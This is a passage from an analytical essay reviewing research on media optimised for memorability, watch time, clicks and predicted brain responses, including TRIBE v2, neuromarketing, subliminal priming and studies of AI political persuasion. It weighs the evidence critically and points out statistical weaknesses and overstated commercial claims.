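The researchers tested the pictures in an online memory game. Each picture appeared for 0.6 seconds, and players pressed a key when they saw a repeat. Repeats came about one to three minutes after the first showing. Recognition rose with every step from the lowest setting to the highest, and the odds of recognizing a picture slightly more than doubled over the whole range. For example, if people recognized 60% of the least memorable versions, they would recognize about 76% of the most memorable ones. People found it equally hard to tell the pictures from real photographs at every setting,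 so the more memorable versions didn't look more artificial.

A higher recognition rate doesn't necessarily mean better memory. In *Modulating human memory for complex scenes with artificially generated images*, Kyle-Davidson, Bors and Evans (2022) generated kitchen scenes meant to be easy or hard to remember. People recognized 45% of repeats of the memorable scenes and 39% of the others. But they also wrongly claimed to have seen 20% of the memorable scenes before, compared with 16% of the others.

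Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate real memory from a general readiness to say "seen it". Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.72 for both sets of scenes. The memorable scenes may therefore only have felt more familiar, which could be enough for an advertiser. But the difference in false claims wasn't statistically significant, so the memory gain may still be real.

Kyle-Davidson and colleagues also found no significant correlation between an independent memorability predictor's scores for their pictures and how often people recognized those pictures. Computer scores alone are therefore weak evidence of an effect on memory. This limitation applies to newer methods such as *CogBlender* (2026), which adjusts a picture's emotional tone and memorability together and measures memorability with MemNet.

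The same team's later paper, *From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026), extended the idea to video and added predicted brain responses. Its program, MemCrafter, works in rounds.

1. A video generator makes a five-second clip from a written prompt.
2. TRIBE v2, Meta's encoding model, predicts how strongly the clip would activate each of 200 brain regions.
3. A weighted sum of these predictions gives a memorability score. The researchers fitted the weights to videos that people had already taken memory tests on.
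4. A language model sees the score and the contribution of each region, then rewrites the prompt. A second AI system checks that the clip still shows what the user asked for.

After 20 rounds, the program keeps the clip that best combines memorability with faithfulness to the original prompt. In one example, a fox leaping through snow became a close-up of a fox that bursts upward and plunges face-first into a drift, a change a human director might well have suggested.

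Thirty people watched a stream of videos and pressed a key when one repeated. They recognized 85.0% of the MemCrafter videos and 77.1% of the videos from Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator that the researchers had also told to make memorable videos. The difference is statistically significant, but MemCrafter used another generator, LTX-2.5, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the optimization.

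The test also can't show that the predicted brain responses helped. Removing the regional feedback lowered MemCrafter's memorability scores, but those scores came from the same brain-based model that guided the search. The full method raised LTX-2.5's average score from 0.759 to 0.908 on its own measure, but only from 0.847 to 0.871 on an independent predictor. A better human test would use one generator throughout and compare MemCrafter with an ordinary memorability predictor that uses no brain data.

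### How a feed learns what keeps people watching

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show each person. *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) describes one used by Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, which predicts how long a user will watch each candidate and favours those with longer predictions. A simple version of such a system could combine clicks and watch time like this:

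score = probability of a click × expected watch time after a click

If a user has a 10% chance of clicking on a cooking video and would then watch for 60 seconds, the video scores 6. A football video with a 4% chance of a click and an expected watch time of 200 seconds after the click scores 8, so the system ranks it first. The system then records what the user does and uses this to improve its predictions.

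A recommender runs a closed loop that measures behavior instead of brain activity. It uses watch time to decide what to show next, much as Ponce and colleagues used a neuron's firing rate. It doesn't need a model of why a video holds attention. It also has far more data. If ten million people each watch 100 videos a day, they provide a billion responses a day, compared with 20,000 viewings in one of Ponce and colleagues' full runs.

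Improvements to a mature system are usually small. In a six-day test on Kuaishou, the new prediction method increased time in the app by 0.112%, or about four seconds per hour. That test compared two versions of an optimized feed, so it doesn't show how much optimization adds overall. Experiments that remove a feature give a better idea of that.

### Switching off the algorithm or autoplay

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The change substantially reduced the time these users spent on both platforms.

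An experiment on X found a smaller and less symmetrical effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. At the end, 82.1% of those who switched reported using X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

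Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. The algorithm also shifted some political attitudes, but neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly affected wellbeing.

Autoplay keeps people watching without changing what they watch. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) asked 38 US Netflix users to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and another 38 to leave it on, then compared their viewing records with those from the previous six months.

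Turning autoplay off shortened the average viewing session by 17.6 minutes, from a usual length of about 56. It also reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes relative to the group that kept autoplay on. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less with autoplay off.

People with autoplay off took only about 24 seconds longer to start the next programme, and some said the pause made them notice how many episodes they had watched. However, the records cover everything Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the reduction in minutes played may have come from time when no one was watching.

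### Content generated for clicks

Recommenders choose among existing items, but companies have begun to train systems that also create new ones. Advertisers often optimize for click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it.

AI can raise click rates just by choosing better pictures. In month-long tests on the shopping site Taobao, *Creative4U* (2025) reports that an AI image selector produced 2.4% more clicks than an earlier automated method. If 50 of every 1,000 viewers clicked with the earlier method, about 51 would click with the AI selector. The gain fell to 1.3% when Taobao's live ranking system made the final choice, presumably because that system was already learning from clicks.

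*Generative Modeling with Multi-Instance Reward Learning for E-commerce Creative Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns from user feedback how to combine advertising elements. In a live test on a large shopping platform, the system increased both clicks and advertising revenue. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar approach to writing ad text, with real clicks as the training signal.

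Live feedback remains important because predictions of what people will click on can be badly wrong. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model trained on past advertising experiments scored AI-written advertisements before a live test. The advertisement it scored highest finished 43rd out of 50 in that test. The researchers therefore use the model to help generate and shortlist candidates, then pick the winner based on how real users respond.

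AI-generated content can also increase viewing indirectly. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes a large experiment that offered some video creators AI-written titles. Viewers watched their videos for 0.9% longer in total. The titles seem to have worked mainly by helping the recommender match videos to interested users, rather than by attracting viewers with their wording.

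*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes the closest thing to a feed that makes its own videos. The system infers a user's interests, writes instructions for each shot and sends them to AI programs that produce the pictures, sound and effects. In one example, it made a video for a woman aged 25 to 34 who was interested in baby care and good-value household goods. It learns mainly from user feedback. Adding a reward for matching the user's interests raised an automated score for that match from 0.707 to 0.828, but a higher score doesn't establish that people watch for longer.

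### Holding attention against a person's wishes

More watch time can mean people are getting what they want. *Every Article Deserves a Video* (2026) reports a ten-day test in which the video company Dailymotion replaced random videos on the pages of news sites and other publishers with videos related to the article. Average viewing time rose by 21% among visitors who pressed play. Few people would call this manipulation, because a relevant video is more useful to the reader.

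The Netflix results are harder to interpret. Before the experiment, 62% of participants said they did not like programmes to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on, which is the default. Yet 95% felt in control of how long they watched, and 84% thought the amount was reasonable. After trying Netflix without autoplay, about half planned to turn it back on and a third planned to keep it off. The researchers excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, so the study probably missed some of the people who disliked it most.

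Autoplay may have been holding attention against the wishes of the third who wanted it off. The half who wanted it back may have found the convenience worth the extra minutes, but they chose without knowing the study's results. Some also gave habit as a reason, which is weak evidence of a considered preference.

In a stronger experiment, researchers would ask participants before each session how long they wanted to watch, then switch autoplay on or off at random. The next day, they would ask participants whether they were glad they had watched as long as they did. Finally, they would show participants their own results and let them choose an autoplay setting for the next month, with both options equally easy to select.

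Suppose a woman plans to watch for 30 minutes, but watches for 60 with autoplay and 35 without it. If she regrets the longer sessions and chooses to keep autoplay off, that would be good evidence that the feature works against her wishes. A gap between her plans and behavior isn't enough by itself, because people can change their minds for good reasons. She might watch for 60 minutes because the film is excellent and be glad the next day.

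Researchers can test feeds in a similar way. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in the platform's order and the other ranked by a personal value. Both drew on the same pool of about 270 posts, so the comparison tests the ranking rather than the supply of posts. But people may prefer the value-ranked feed in a side-by-side comparison and still spend more time on the other one at home. To find out which they want, researchers would need to let them use each feed for a few weeks before choosing.

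## Neuromarketing and predicted brain responses

A recommender learns what holds attention by showing people content and recording what they do. Neuromarketing companies try to find this out before a campaign begins by measuring the brain activity or other bodily reactions of a small group. For example, a company might show five versions of an advertisement to 30 people wearing EEG caps, then release the version that produced the strongest response.

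Here, advertisers use brain responses to choose among messages, not to design a message that produces a chosen brain state. The public sees an advertisement that a creative team made in the usual way. *A video intervention reduces racial bias in a representative sample* describes a use that few people would object to. Researchers ranked videos about the harms of prejudice by viewers' bodily responses to find the one most likely to change attitudes.

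Choosing among advertisements becomes more like stimulus synthesis as the number of candidates grows. Picking the best of five is a very small search. If AI wrote 10,000 versions and a brain model ranked them, the process would be much like NEvo's search for videos. How much influence this could give an advertiser depends on how closely measured or predicted brain responses track what the public later does.

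### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a small sample of people to predict how a much larger population will behave. Its most surprising claim is that this brain activity sometimes predicts the population's behavior better than the sample's stated opinions do.

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore published an early example, *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, in 2012. They scanned the brains of 27 teenagers as they listened to clips of songs by little-known artists, then added up each song's sales over the next three years. Songs that produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area that responds to expected rewards, tended to sell more. The correlation was weak, but the teenagers' ratings of the songs didn't predict sales at all.

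In *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014) measured how similarly people's brains responded, rather than how strongly. Inter-subject correlation is high when different viewers' EEG signals rise and fall together. The researchers recorded EEG from 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*, which had already aired. Scenes with higher inter-subject correlation had drawn more tweets during the original broadcast (a correlation of 0.40). The measure also correlated with the size of the television audience from minute to minute (0.60).

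Twelve people then watched 20 Super Bowl advertisements that a large online audience had already rated. The EEG measure correlated with the online audience's ratings at 0.81, accounting for 66% of the variation in them. With only 20 advertisements, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.92. It correlated less well with the 12 viewers' own ratings, at 0.51.

However, those viewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the public's, explaining 59% of the variation. Asking 12 people what they thought of the advertisements therefore worked almost as well as recording their brain activity, and cost far less.

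### Crowdfunding and news sharing

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tested forecasts of crowdfunding outcomes. Thirty people in an fMRI scanner saw 36 documentary film proposals from Kickstarter and decided whether to contribute. The researchers then waited to see which projects reached their funding targets.

Ratings predicted each person's own choices with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for brain activity. Brain activity was better at predicting how the projects fared with the public. A model based on the participants' ratings and choices classified the projects' outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing. A model based on activity in a few chosen brain areas reached 59.1%, and one that used the whole brain reached 67%. In a second experiment with 32 people and 36 new projects, accuracy was 55.8% for behavior and 61.1% for the chosen brain areas.

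Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted the public's decisions in both experiments. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps combine different considerations into a judgment of value, predicted participants' own choices but not the public's. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people share a quick emotional reaction, then weigh it against personal considerations that vary from one person to the next. For example, someone may be excited by a mountaineering film but decline to fund it because their rent is due.

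These accuracies are modest, since 59.1% is about 21 correct forecasts out of 36 and a coin toss would average 18. In the first experiment, 83% of the projects illustrated with a face succeeded, compared with 17% of those illustrated with a place and 50% of those with mostly text. Anyone who knew this pattern could have classified about 26 of the 36 projects (72%) correctly without any brain scans. However, that rule benefits from hindsight, and the link with the nucleus accumbens remained when the researchers took the type of picture into account.

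In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would have been as accurate as the brain model (61.1%). The researchers compare accuracy with 50%, which is a fair baseline only if they balanced successes and failures first. They describe doing this for individual choices but not for the public's decisions. The better evidence is that activity in the nucleus accumbens was significantly related to funding in both experiments.

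Studies of news sharing found a similar result. Scholz, Baek and colleagues (2017), in *A neural model of valuation and information virality*, scanned two groups of 41 and 39 people as they responded to 80 *New York Times* articles. Value-related brain activity helped predict how widely the public had shared each article, even after the researchers accounted for the article's characteristics and the participants' stated intentions to share it. They propose that people consider what sharing would say about them and how others would react, and that the brain combines the two into a single value. Doré, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity*, found that a reward-related pattern across the whole brain added information beyond activity in individual regions.

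### How much brain data adds to ratings

*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), led by Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan and Emily Falk, is the largest pooled analysis so far. It combined raw data from 16 fMRI datasets covering 572 people and 739 messages, including advertisements, health campaigns and crowdfunding appeals. More effective messages tended to produce more activity in brain areas involved in reward and in thinking about other people's minds. Brain activity also provided some information about a message's success with the public that participants' ratings did not.

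The effect was small. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that it was about 0.22 standard deviations for the public's response. That is roughly a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in effectiveness. The part of the effect that ratings couldn't have supplied is probably even smaller.

A weak predictor can still be useful to someone with many candidates. If brain responses correlate with effectiveness at 0.11, the advertisement with the strongest response out of five would, on average, be more effective than about 54% of advertisements. The one with the strongest response out of 100 would be more effective than about 58%. But scanning 30 people while they watch 100 advertisements is expensive, and a live test of clicks measures the outcome directly.

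Brain data may be more useful when the sample differs from the public. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) compared forecasts for online markets that resembled their participants with forecasts for markets that didn't. The accuracy of forecasts based on behavior depended on how representative the sample was, while forecasts based on brain activity remained significant either way. A company that could test only university students might therefore learn something from scanning them that it would miss by asking their opinions.

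The meaning of a brain signal for a campaign also depends on the message. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, activity in emotion-related areas was associated in the pooled data with a message's success among the public, but not with the scanned people's own responses. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* reports that in a national anti-smoking campaign, banners that produced stronger brain patterns of negative emotion received fewer clicks. An advertiser who maximized emotional activity could therefore end up with a worse campaign.

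*Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking* (Chan, Boksem and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 113 people who watched 85 video advertisements. Three seconds into an advertisement, brain activity associated with emotion and memory began to predict how much people would like it. The predictive power of the emotion-related activity peaked early and then fell, so an average over the whole advertisement could miss it.

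All of this evidence is correlational. A message may be effective because it excites the reward system, or something else, such as an offer that people want, may cause both the excitement and the effectiveness. Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan that a major goal is to design messages that activate the reward and social systems and test whether they work better. In those experiments, researchers would try to change brain activity as well as measure it.

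### Small samples, flexible analysis and secret methods

Many neuromarketing studies are very small. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI video ads prompted emotional reactions in a small laboratory study*, describes one that used EEG and eye tracking on 20 university students to compare two videos, one made with AI and one with human actors. An experiment with only two videos can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of other differences between them.

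Defenders can point to the pooled analysis, which found small but consistent effects across hundreds of messages. Genevsky and colleagues also report that models based on any one participant's brain data classified project outcomes better than chance, so the result didn't depend on a few unusually good forecasters. But all the participants saw the same 36 projects, and adding more participants wouldn't make up for a narrow selection.

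Flexible analysis is harder to detect from outside. A brain recording allows many choices about which area to examine, which seconds to include and which outcome to predict. If a team tries six areas and three time windows, and none has any real connection with the outcome, the chance that at least one of the 18 comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level is about 60%:

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

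This assumes the comparisons are independent, which they rarely are, but the problem remains when they overlap. For example, Dmochowski and colleagues averaged EEG similarity over the previous three minutes to predict the size of the television audience. They openly report that the relationship was strongest with a window of about three to four minutes. A team that tried several windows and reported only the best would make its method look more accurate than it is.

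The best answer is to fix the choices in advance and repeat the experiment. Genevsky and colleagues took the locations of their brain areas from earlier research and ran a second study. The pooled analysis applied one procedure to all 16 datasets, and the team has released its data and code. However, members of that team had run all of the original experiments. If other researchers got null results and left them unpublished, the pooled effect could be too large.

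Commercial accuracy claims are often far higher than the academic ones. *A video intervention reduces racial bias* reports that a measure called Immersion, which combines signals linked to attention and emotion, predicts hit songs three months in advance with 97% accuracy. Immersion's developers spent 15 years looking for combinations of signals that would predict behavior and weighted them to maximize accuracy. Unless the formula was tested on songs that played no part in this tuning, the 97% figure may reflect only how well it fits past hits.

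Vendors can reasonably reply that their formulas are trade secrets and that clients care about results. A client can still test a secret method. The client could give the vendor 100 old advertisements without their sales figures, then check whether the vendor's ranking predicts sales better than a ranking by 30 ordinary people. If it doesn't, the brain technology has added nothing to the prediction.

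Academic researchers are often more cautious than vendors. *Perspective-taking in video advertising*, an EEG study published in July 2026, calls its findings "highly preliminary" and notes that it had no behavioral measures to confirm what the EEG patterns meant.

### How TRIBE v2 predicts a brain response

Encoding models could let companies test advertisements without paying for brain scans. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text, so a company could score an advertisement in minutes without recruiting participants.

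D'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on 25 people, who had spent about 450 hours in scanners between them. They tested how well it worked on new subjects using about 670 hours of recordings from another 695 people. News reports often mistakenly describe the model as trained on all 720.

A prediction takes four steps.

1. Three existing networks turn the material into lists of numbers, twice for every second. One processes the video, another the sound and a third (Meta's language model Llama 3.2) the words.
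2. The program compresses each list to 384 numbers and joins the three into a single list of 1,152.
3. A transformer processes 100 seconds at a time, which lets it interpret each moment in the context of the scene around it.
4. A final layer turns the result into a predicted fMRI signal for each second at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain.

The final layer has separate settings for each person in the training data, plus a general setting for anyone else. To train the general setting, the researchers left out the viewer's identity 10% of the time. They also left out the video, sound or text at random, so that the model would still work on a silent film or a podcast.

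The model can match a group's average brain response better than most members' own scans do because it predicts the average directly, whereas a single scan contains noise from heartbeats and head movements and reflects the quirks of one brain. This doesn't mean that the model predicts one person's response more accurately than a scanner measures it. The model's best correlation, about 0.4, accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the group's response.

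The model's predictions for an individual improved significantly when d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it up to an hour of that person's brain recordings. An advertiser would have to scan each target to get this improvement.

The model is also weaker in the parts of the brain that interest marketers most. Its scores in regions beneath the cortex, including the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala, were two to three times lower than in the cortex. Accuracy was still rising with more training data when the experiments ended, so later versions may do better.

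### A test on charts

Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While tested the public version of TRIBE v2 on charts, a kind of picture unfamiliar to the model. Their September 2026 paper, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, compared the model's predictions with the results of an earlier experiment in which 20 people read charts in an fMRI scanner. The charts showed the same data either as scattered bubbles or as a three-dimensional surface.

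The researchers turned each chart into a silent three-second video, ran 60 pairs in colour and 60 in grey through the model, and recorded which type produced the higher predicted response in each brain area. The model's predictions matched the human scans on the direction of the difference in 11 of 14 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least 11 would match about 3% of the time, but neighbouring brain areas aren't independent.

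Agreement was best in visual areas, while some of the smallest predicted differences were in frontal areas. People in the original experiment answered questions about the charts, whereas the model received only pictures. That may explain the weak frontal differences, but it doesn't easily explain why the model predicted the difference in the wrong direction in a parietal area involved in spatial vision. Nasirzadeh Orang and While recommend the model as a supplementary tool for comparing how designs affect perception.

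An advertiser could use such a model to check whether a new layout is likely to change the response in visual areas. Predicting whether people will understand an offer, want it or buy it is much harder. TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model decisions or actions.

### Engagement scores for sale

The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* reports that the code and trained model are publicly available. Nasirzadeh Orang and While needed only about one gigabyte of graphics memory to run their charts through it, so hardware isn't a major obstacle. But public access doesn't by itself give permission for commercial use. A company selling scores would have to comply with the licences for TRIBE v2 and the networks it depends on, including Llama 3.2.

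Developers have already built engagement tools on the model. One, *TRIBE2*, is advertised as a way to "predict where your video loses the viewer". It groups the predicted activity into five zones of the cortex and combines them into an engagement score. According to its page, fMRI signals lag by about five seconds and users should treat each timestamp as approximate. The page gives no evidence that a low score means viewers stop watching.

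The Russian company Neiry Research uses its own data instead. It launched a service called N-Sint in November 2026, as Sostav.ru reported in *ИИ-модель предсказывает реакцию зрителей на рекламу на основе данных нейроисследований* (2026). A customer uploads a video or image and describes the intended audience, and a "synthetic respondent" predicts where a viewer from that audience would look and when they would become bored or amused. Neiry built it from ten years of data on bodily responses to more than 3,000 advertisements.

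Neiry claims a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured emotional engagement, and more than 80% accuracy in predicting changes in attention. The announcement doesn't say how many advertisements the test used or whether the model had been trained on them. Even if the figures are right, they show that the service can predict Neiry's own measurements, not that it can predict sales. Neiry's operations director acknowledges that there is no reference standard for judging whether the system works correctly. Its chief executive presents the service as a quick way to discard weak ideas, and says it doesn't replace a laboratory study.

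Some companies use the language of neuroscience more loosely. In *The appeal of neuro-contextual advertising*, Scardilli (2026) interviewed an executive of Seedtag, an advertising company that says it uses AI and neuroscience to place relevant advertisements with minimal personal data. The company's own term, "neuro-contextual", doesn't imply that anyone has recorded a viewer's brain activity.

### Predicted brain activity and YouTube replays

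*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, July 2026) compared predicted brain activity with the behavior of real viewers. YouTube marks the moments in popular videos that people replay most. If predicted brain activity measures engagement, it should be higher at those moments.

Sahu and Pandey describe the model as TRIBE, the version that won a brain-prediction contest in 2025. However, the model they name as their download is TRIBE v2, which predicts responses at 20,484 points on the cortex, whereas the 2025 version covered 1,000 regions. Their result therefore applies directly to the model behind the newer scoring tools.

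They took the first 60 seconds of 48 videos and reduced the predictions for each second to a single number:

drive = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²) / n)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the predicted responses at the n points on the cortex. If three points had responses of 0.3, −0.3 and 0, the drive would be √(0.18 / 3), or about 0.24. Squaring makes a decrease count as much as an increase of the same size, so the drive measures how far the whole cortex departs from its usual level.

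Comparing this curve directly with the replay curve would be misleading. People often replay the opening of a video, and predicted activity often starts high and declines, so the two curves could match even if the model's predictions didn't distinguish exciting moments from dull ones. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a smooth curve with a single bend to each series, subtracted it, and calculated the correlation between the remainders, which is called a partial correlation.

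The average partial correlation was 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For soundtrack loudness it was 0.040, and the difference was not significant. A computer can measure loudness almost instantly, while TRIBE took 6 to 13 minutes to process one clip on a graphics processor.

The researchers also tried five separate brain networks and three areas involved in value and emotion, and none gave a significant result. They then tested inter-subject correlation, since it had worked for Dmochowski and colleagues. The public model predicts only an average viewer's brain responses, so they built separate encoding models for four people and measured how similar the four predictions were at each moment. That similarity didn't track replays either.

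Noise in the replay data can't explain the result, because the replay curves were consistent enough that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9. The test can't rule out a very small effect, but its confidence interval excludes anything larger than about 0.14.

### Where the false 0.47 came from

One of Sahu and Pandey's own analyses seemed to contradict this result. They trained a program to find the pattern of predicted activity across the cortex that best matched the replays, instead of reducing that activity to a single number. They trained it on 47 videos, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every video. The average correlation was 0.47, even after they removed the smooth single-bend curve.

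Testing on a video left out of training usually guards against false results, but it failed here because the videos shared a pattern that a curve with a single bend couldn't capture. Suppose viewers of most videos replay the first few seconds, skip the introduction and then return where the main content starts. A program that drew this same curve for every new video would score well without using anything specific to that video.

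Sahu and Pandey found three signs that this had happened.

- They ignored the brain predictions completely and used the average replay curve of the training videos as the forecast. This also scored 0.47.
- They compared each forecast with the replay curves of other videos. The correlation was still 0.32, although a forecast about a cooking video should say little about a comedy sketch.
- They removed a more flexible curve with several bends. The correlation fell to 0.14 for the correct video and 0.15 for the wrong ones.

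The last comparison is the most informative, because the forecasts matched the right video no better than the wrong ones once the researchers had removed the common shape. A company that trained an engagement tool on replay data could easily report the 0.47 in good faith.

Sahu and Pandey then looked for the missing information in the three networks that feed the model. The video network may have contained a little of it. Its correlation was 0.12 for the correct video and 0.05 for others, but the difference was only borderline significant. The sound and text networks contained none. The researchers suggest that training a model to predict the typical brain response removes the small moment-to-moment differences that would predict behavior.

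Predicted brain data is more limited than a real scan, which adds new information by recording how people react to the video. An encoding model calculates its prediction from the video alone, so the prediction can't contain any information about the video that wasn't already in the file. The prediction can help only by picking out the features that matter to people, which the model learned from earlier scans. A system trained directly on clicks or watch time can learn the same features without a brain model.

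### What the YouTube test couldn't measure

YouTube shows replay curves only for videos with enough viewers, so the test included no failures. The 48 videos had between 80,000 and 9 billion views, with a median of 13 million. The lack of failures matters most for a second analysis, in which predicted brain activity had no significant relationship with total views or likes. A model might separate successful videos from failures and still be unable to rank the successful ones. Testing that would require a sample with many successful videos and many failures.

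Replays are also an imperfect measure of engagement, because people may go back to catch a word they missed or copy a recipe. The creator's own record of when viewers leave would be a better measure, and it would match what the scoring tools are claimed to predict.

The most important gap is that the public model predicts activity only on the surface of the brain, and the nucleus accumbens lies far beneath it. Activity there forecast which songs and crowdfunding projects would succeed, so the test didn't examine the signal with the best record. Those forecasts were also about whole songs or projects, not which second of a video people would replay. Sahu and Pandey propose building a model that includes the nucleus accumbens next, but TRIBE v2's low scores for regions beneath the cortex suggest that this will be difficult.

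## Optimized content and belief

A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as that a medicine is safe. Marketing research mostly measures whether people like, remember or buy something. Most experiments on changing minds measure attitudes rather than beliefs, such as support for a policy, which people can rate from 0 to 100.

People usually change their minds because someone gives them a message, often with reasons. Media designed to target the brain would be a new kind of influence if a sight or sound could change a belief without a message or reasons. Psychologists have tested a related idea for decades by showing people words too briefly for them to notice.

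### Subliminal messages

In 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have secretly flashed "EAT POPCORN" and "DRINK COKE" onto a cinema screen. He said that Coke sales rose by 18% and popcorn sales by more than 50%. He had invented the experiment to save his failing business. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. Vicary admitted five years later that it was "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*.

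Later laboratory experiments tested the more modest idea that a hidden word might strengthen a desire people already have. This is a form of priming, or showing someone a word or picture to influence what they do next. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, asked 81 students not to eat or drink for three hours, then gave half of them water. For some students, the words "thirst" and "dry" flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds at a time, followed by a row of x's to hide them, while others saw neutral words. In a separate check, people couldn't identify the words any better than by guessing.

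The students then tasted two sweet drinks. Among those still thirsty, the ones who had been shown the thirst words drank more. The words had no detectable effect on students who had just drunk water, but a direct test of whether they worked better on thirsty people wasn't significant, so the difference between thirsty and non-thirsty students may be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 35 thirsty students, the hidden words made a fully visible advertisement for a thirst-quenching drink more persuasive.

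Other teams flashed brand names in a way meant to be too brief to notice. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, found that flashing "Lipton Ice" made people favour that drink, but only if they were thirsty. Bermeitinger and colleagues found a similar effect for dextrose pills when people were tired. In an online study of 140 people, Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, found that flashing "Red Bull" raised participants' stated intention to order one from 2.6 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale. The researchers couldn't control the display timing on participants' own computers, so some may have glimpsed the words.

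These effects may not last long enough to influence what people buy in a shop. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) still found an influence on behavior after more than five seconds, longer than researchers generally expected. But when Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, put a 15-minute delay between the hidden brand name and a choice in a simulated store, the effect disappeared. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge reports some hints of an effect in a first experiment on 230 people, but none in a second on 146 thirsty people.

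### What the priming literature adds up to

Bustin and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis that found an average correlation of about 0.06 for subliminal persuasion, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in people's responses. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger meta-analysis, seems more favourable to priming. It combined 862 effects from experiments with hidden and visible primes. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, and hidden primes did about as well as visible ones. At that size, a randomly chosen person shown the prime would score higher than a randomly chosen person not shown it about 60% of the time.

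The average may be too high because successful experiments are more likely to be published. Dai and colleagues applied several corrections for this, and most left a smaller but significant effect. One that assumed severe bias towards positive results reduced the effect to 0.03. Experiments registered in advance averaged 0.02, though they supplied only 13 effects. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) adds that the results vary so much that a new experiment could easily find an effect in the opposite direction.

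Repeating the original experiments avoids much of this problem. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of priming experiments, mostly on how subtle cues affect behavior and judgment. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations in the 18 replications that involved an author of the original experiment, and 0.002 in the 52 by independent teams. None of the independent replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

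Defenders of priming argue that the effects depend on details that outsiders may get wrong. If so, the effects would be of little use to someone trying to influence millions of people in uncontrolled conditions. The thirst experiments measured drinking, liking and choice. Even if their results are real, the hidden words strengthened an existing want and didn't convince anyone of anything new.

### AI systems that argue openly

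The evidence for persuasion is much stronger when people can read the message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one side of a political issue from a set of 707. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after.

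The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In separate comparisons, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

One way of making the models more persuasive closely resembles stimulus synthesis.

1. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion.
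2. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The program sent the reply with the highest predicted effect.

The scoring model does the same job as an encoding model in image design, but it predicts people's stated opinions instead of their brain responses. It added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models and about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. It raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

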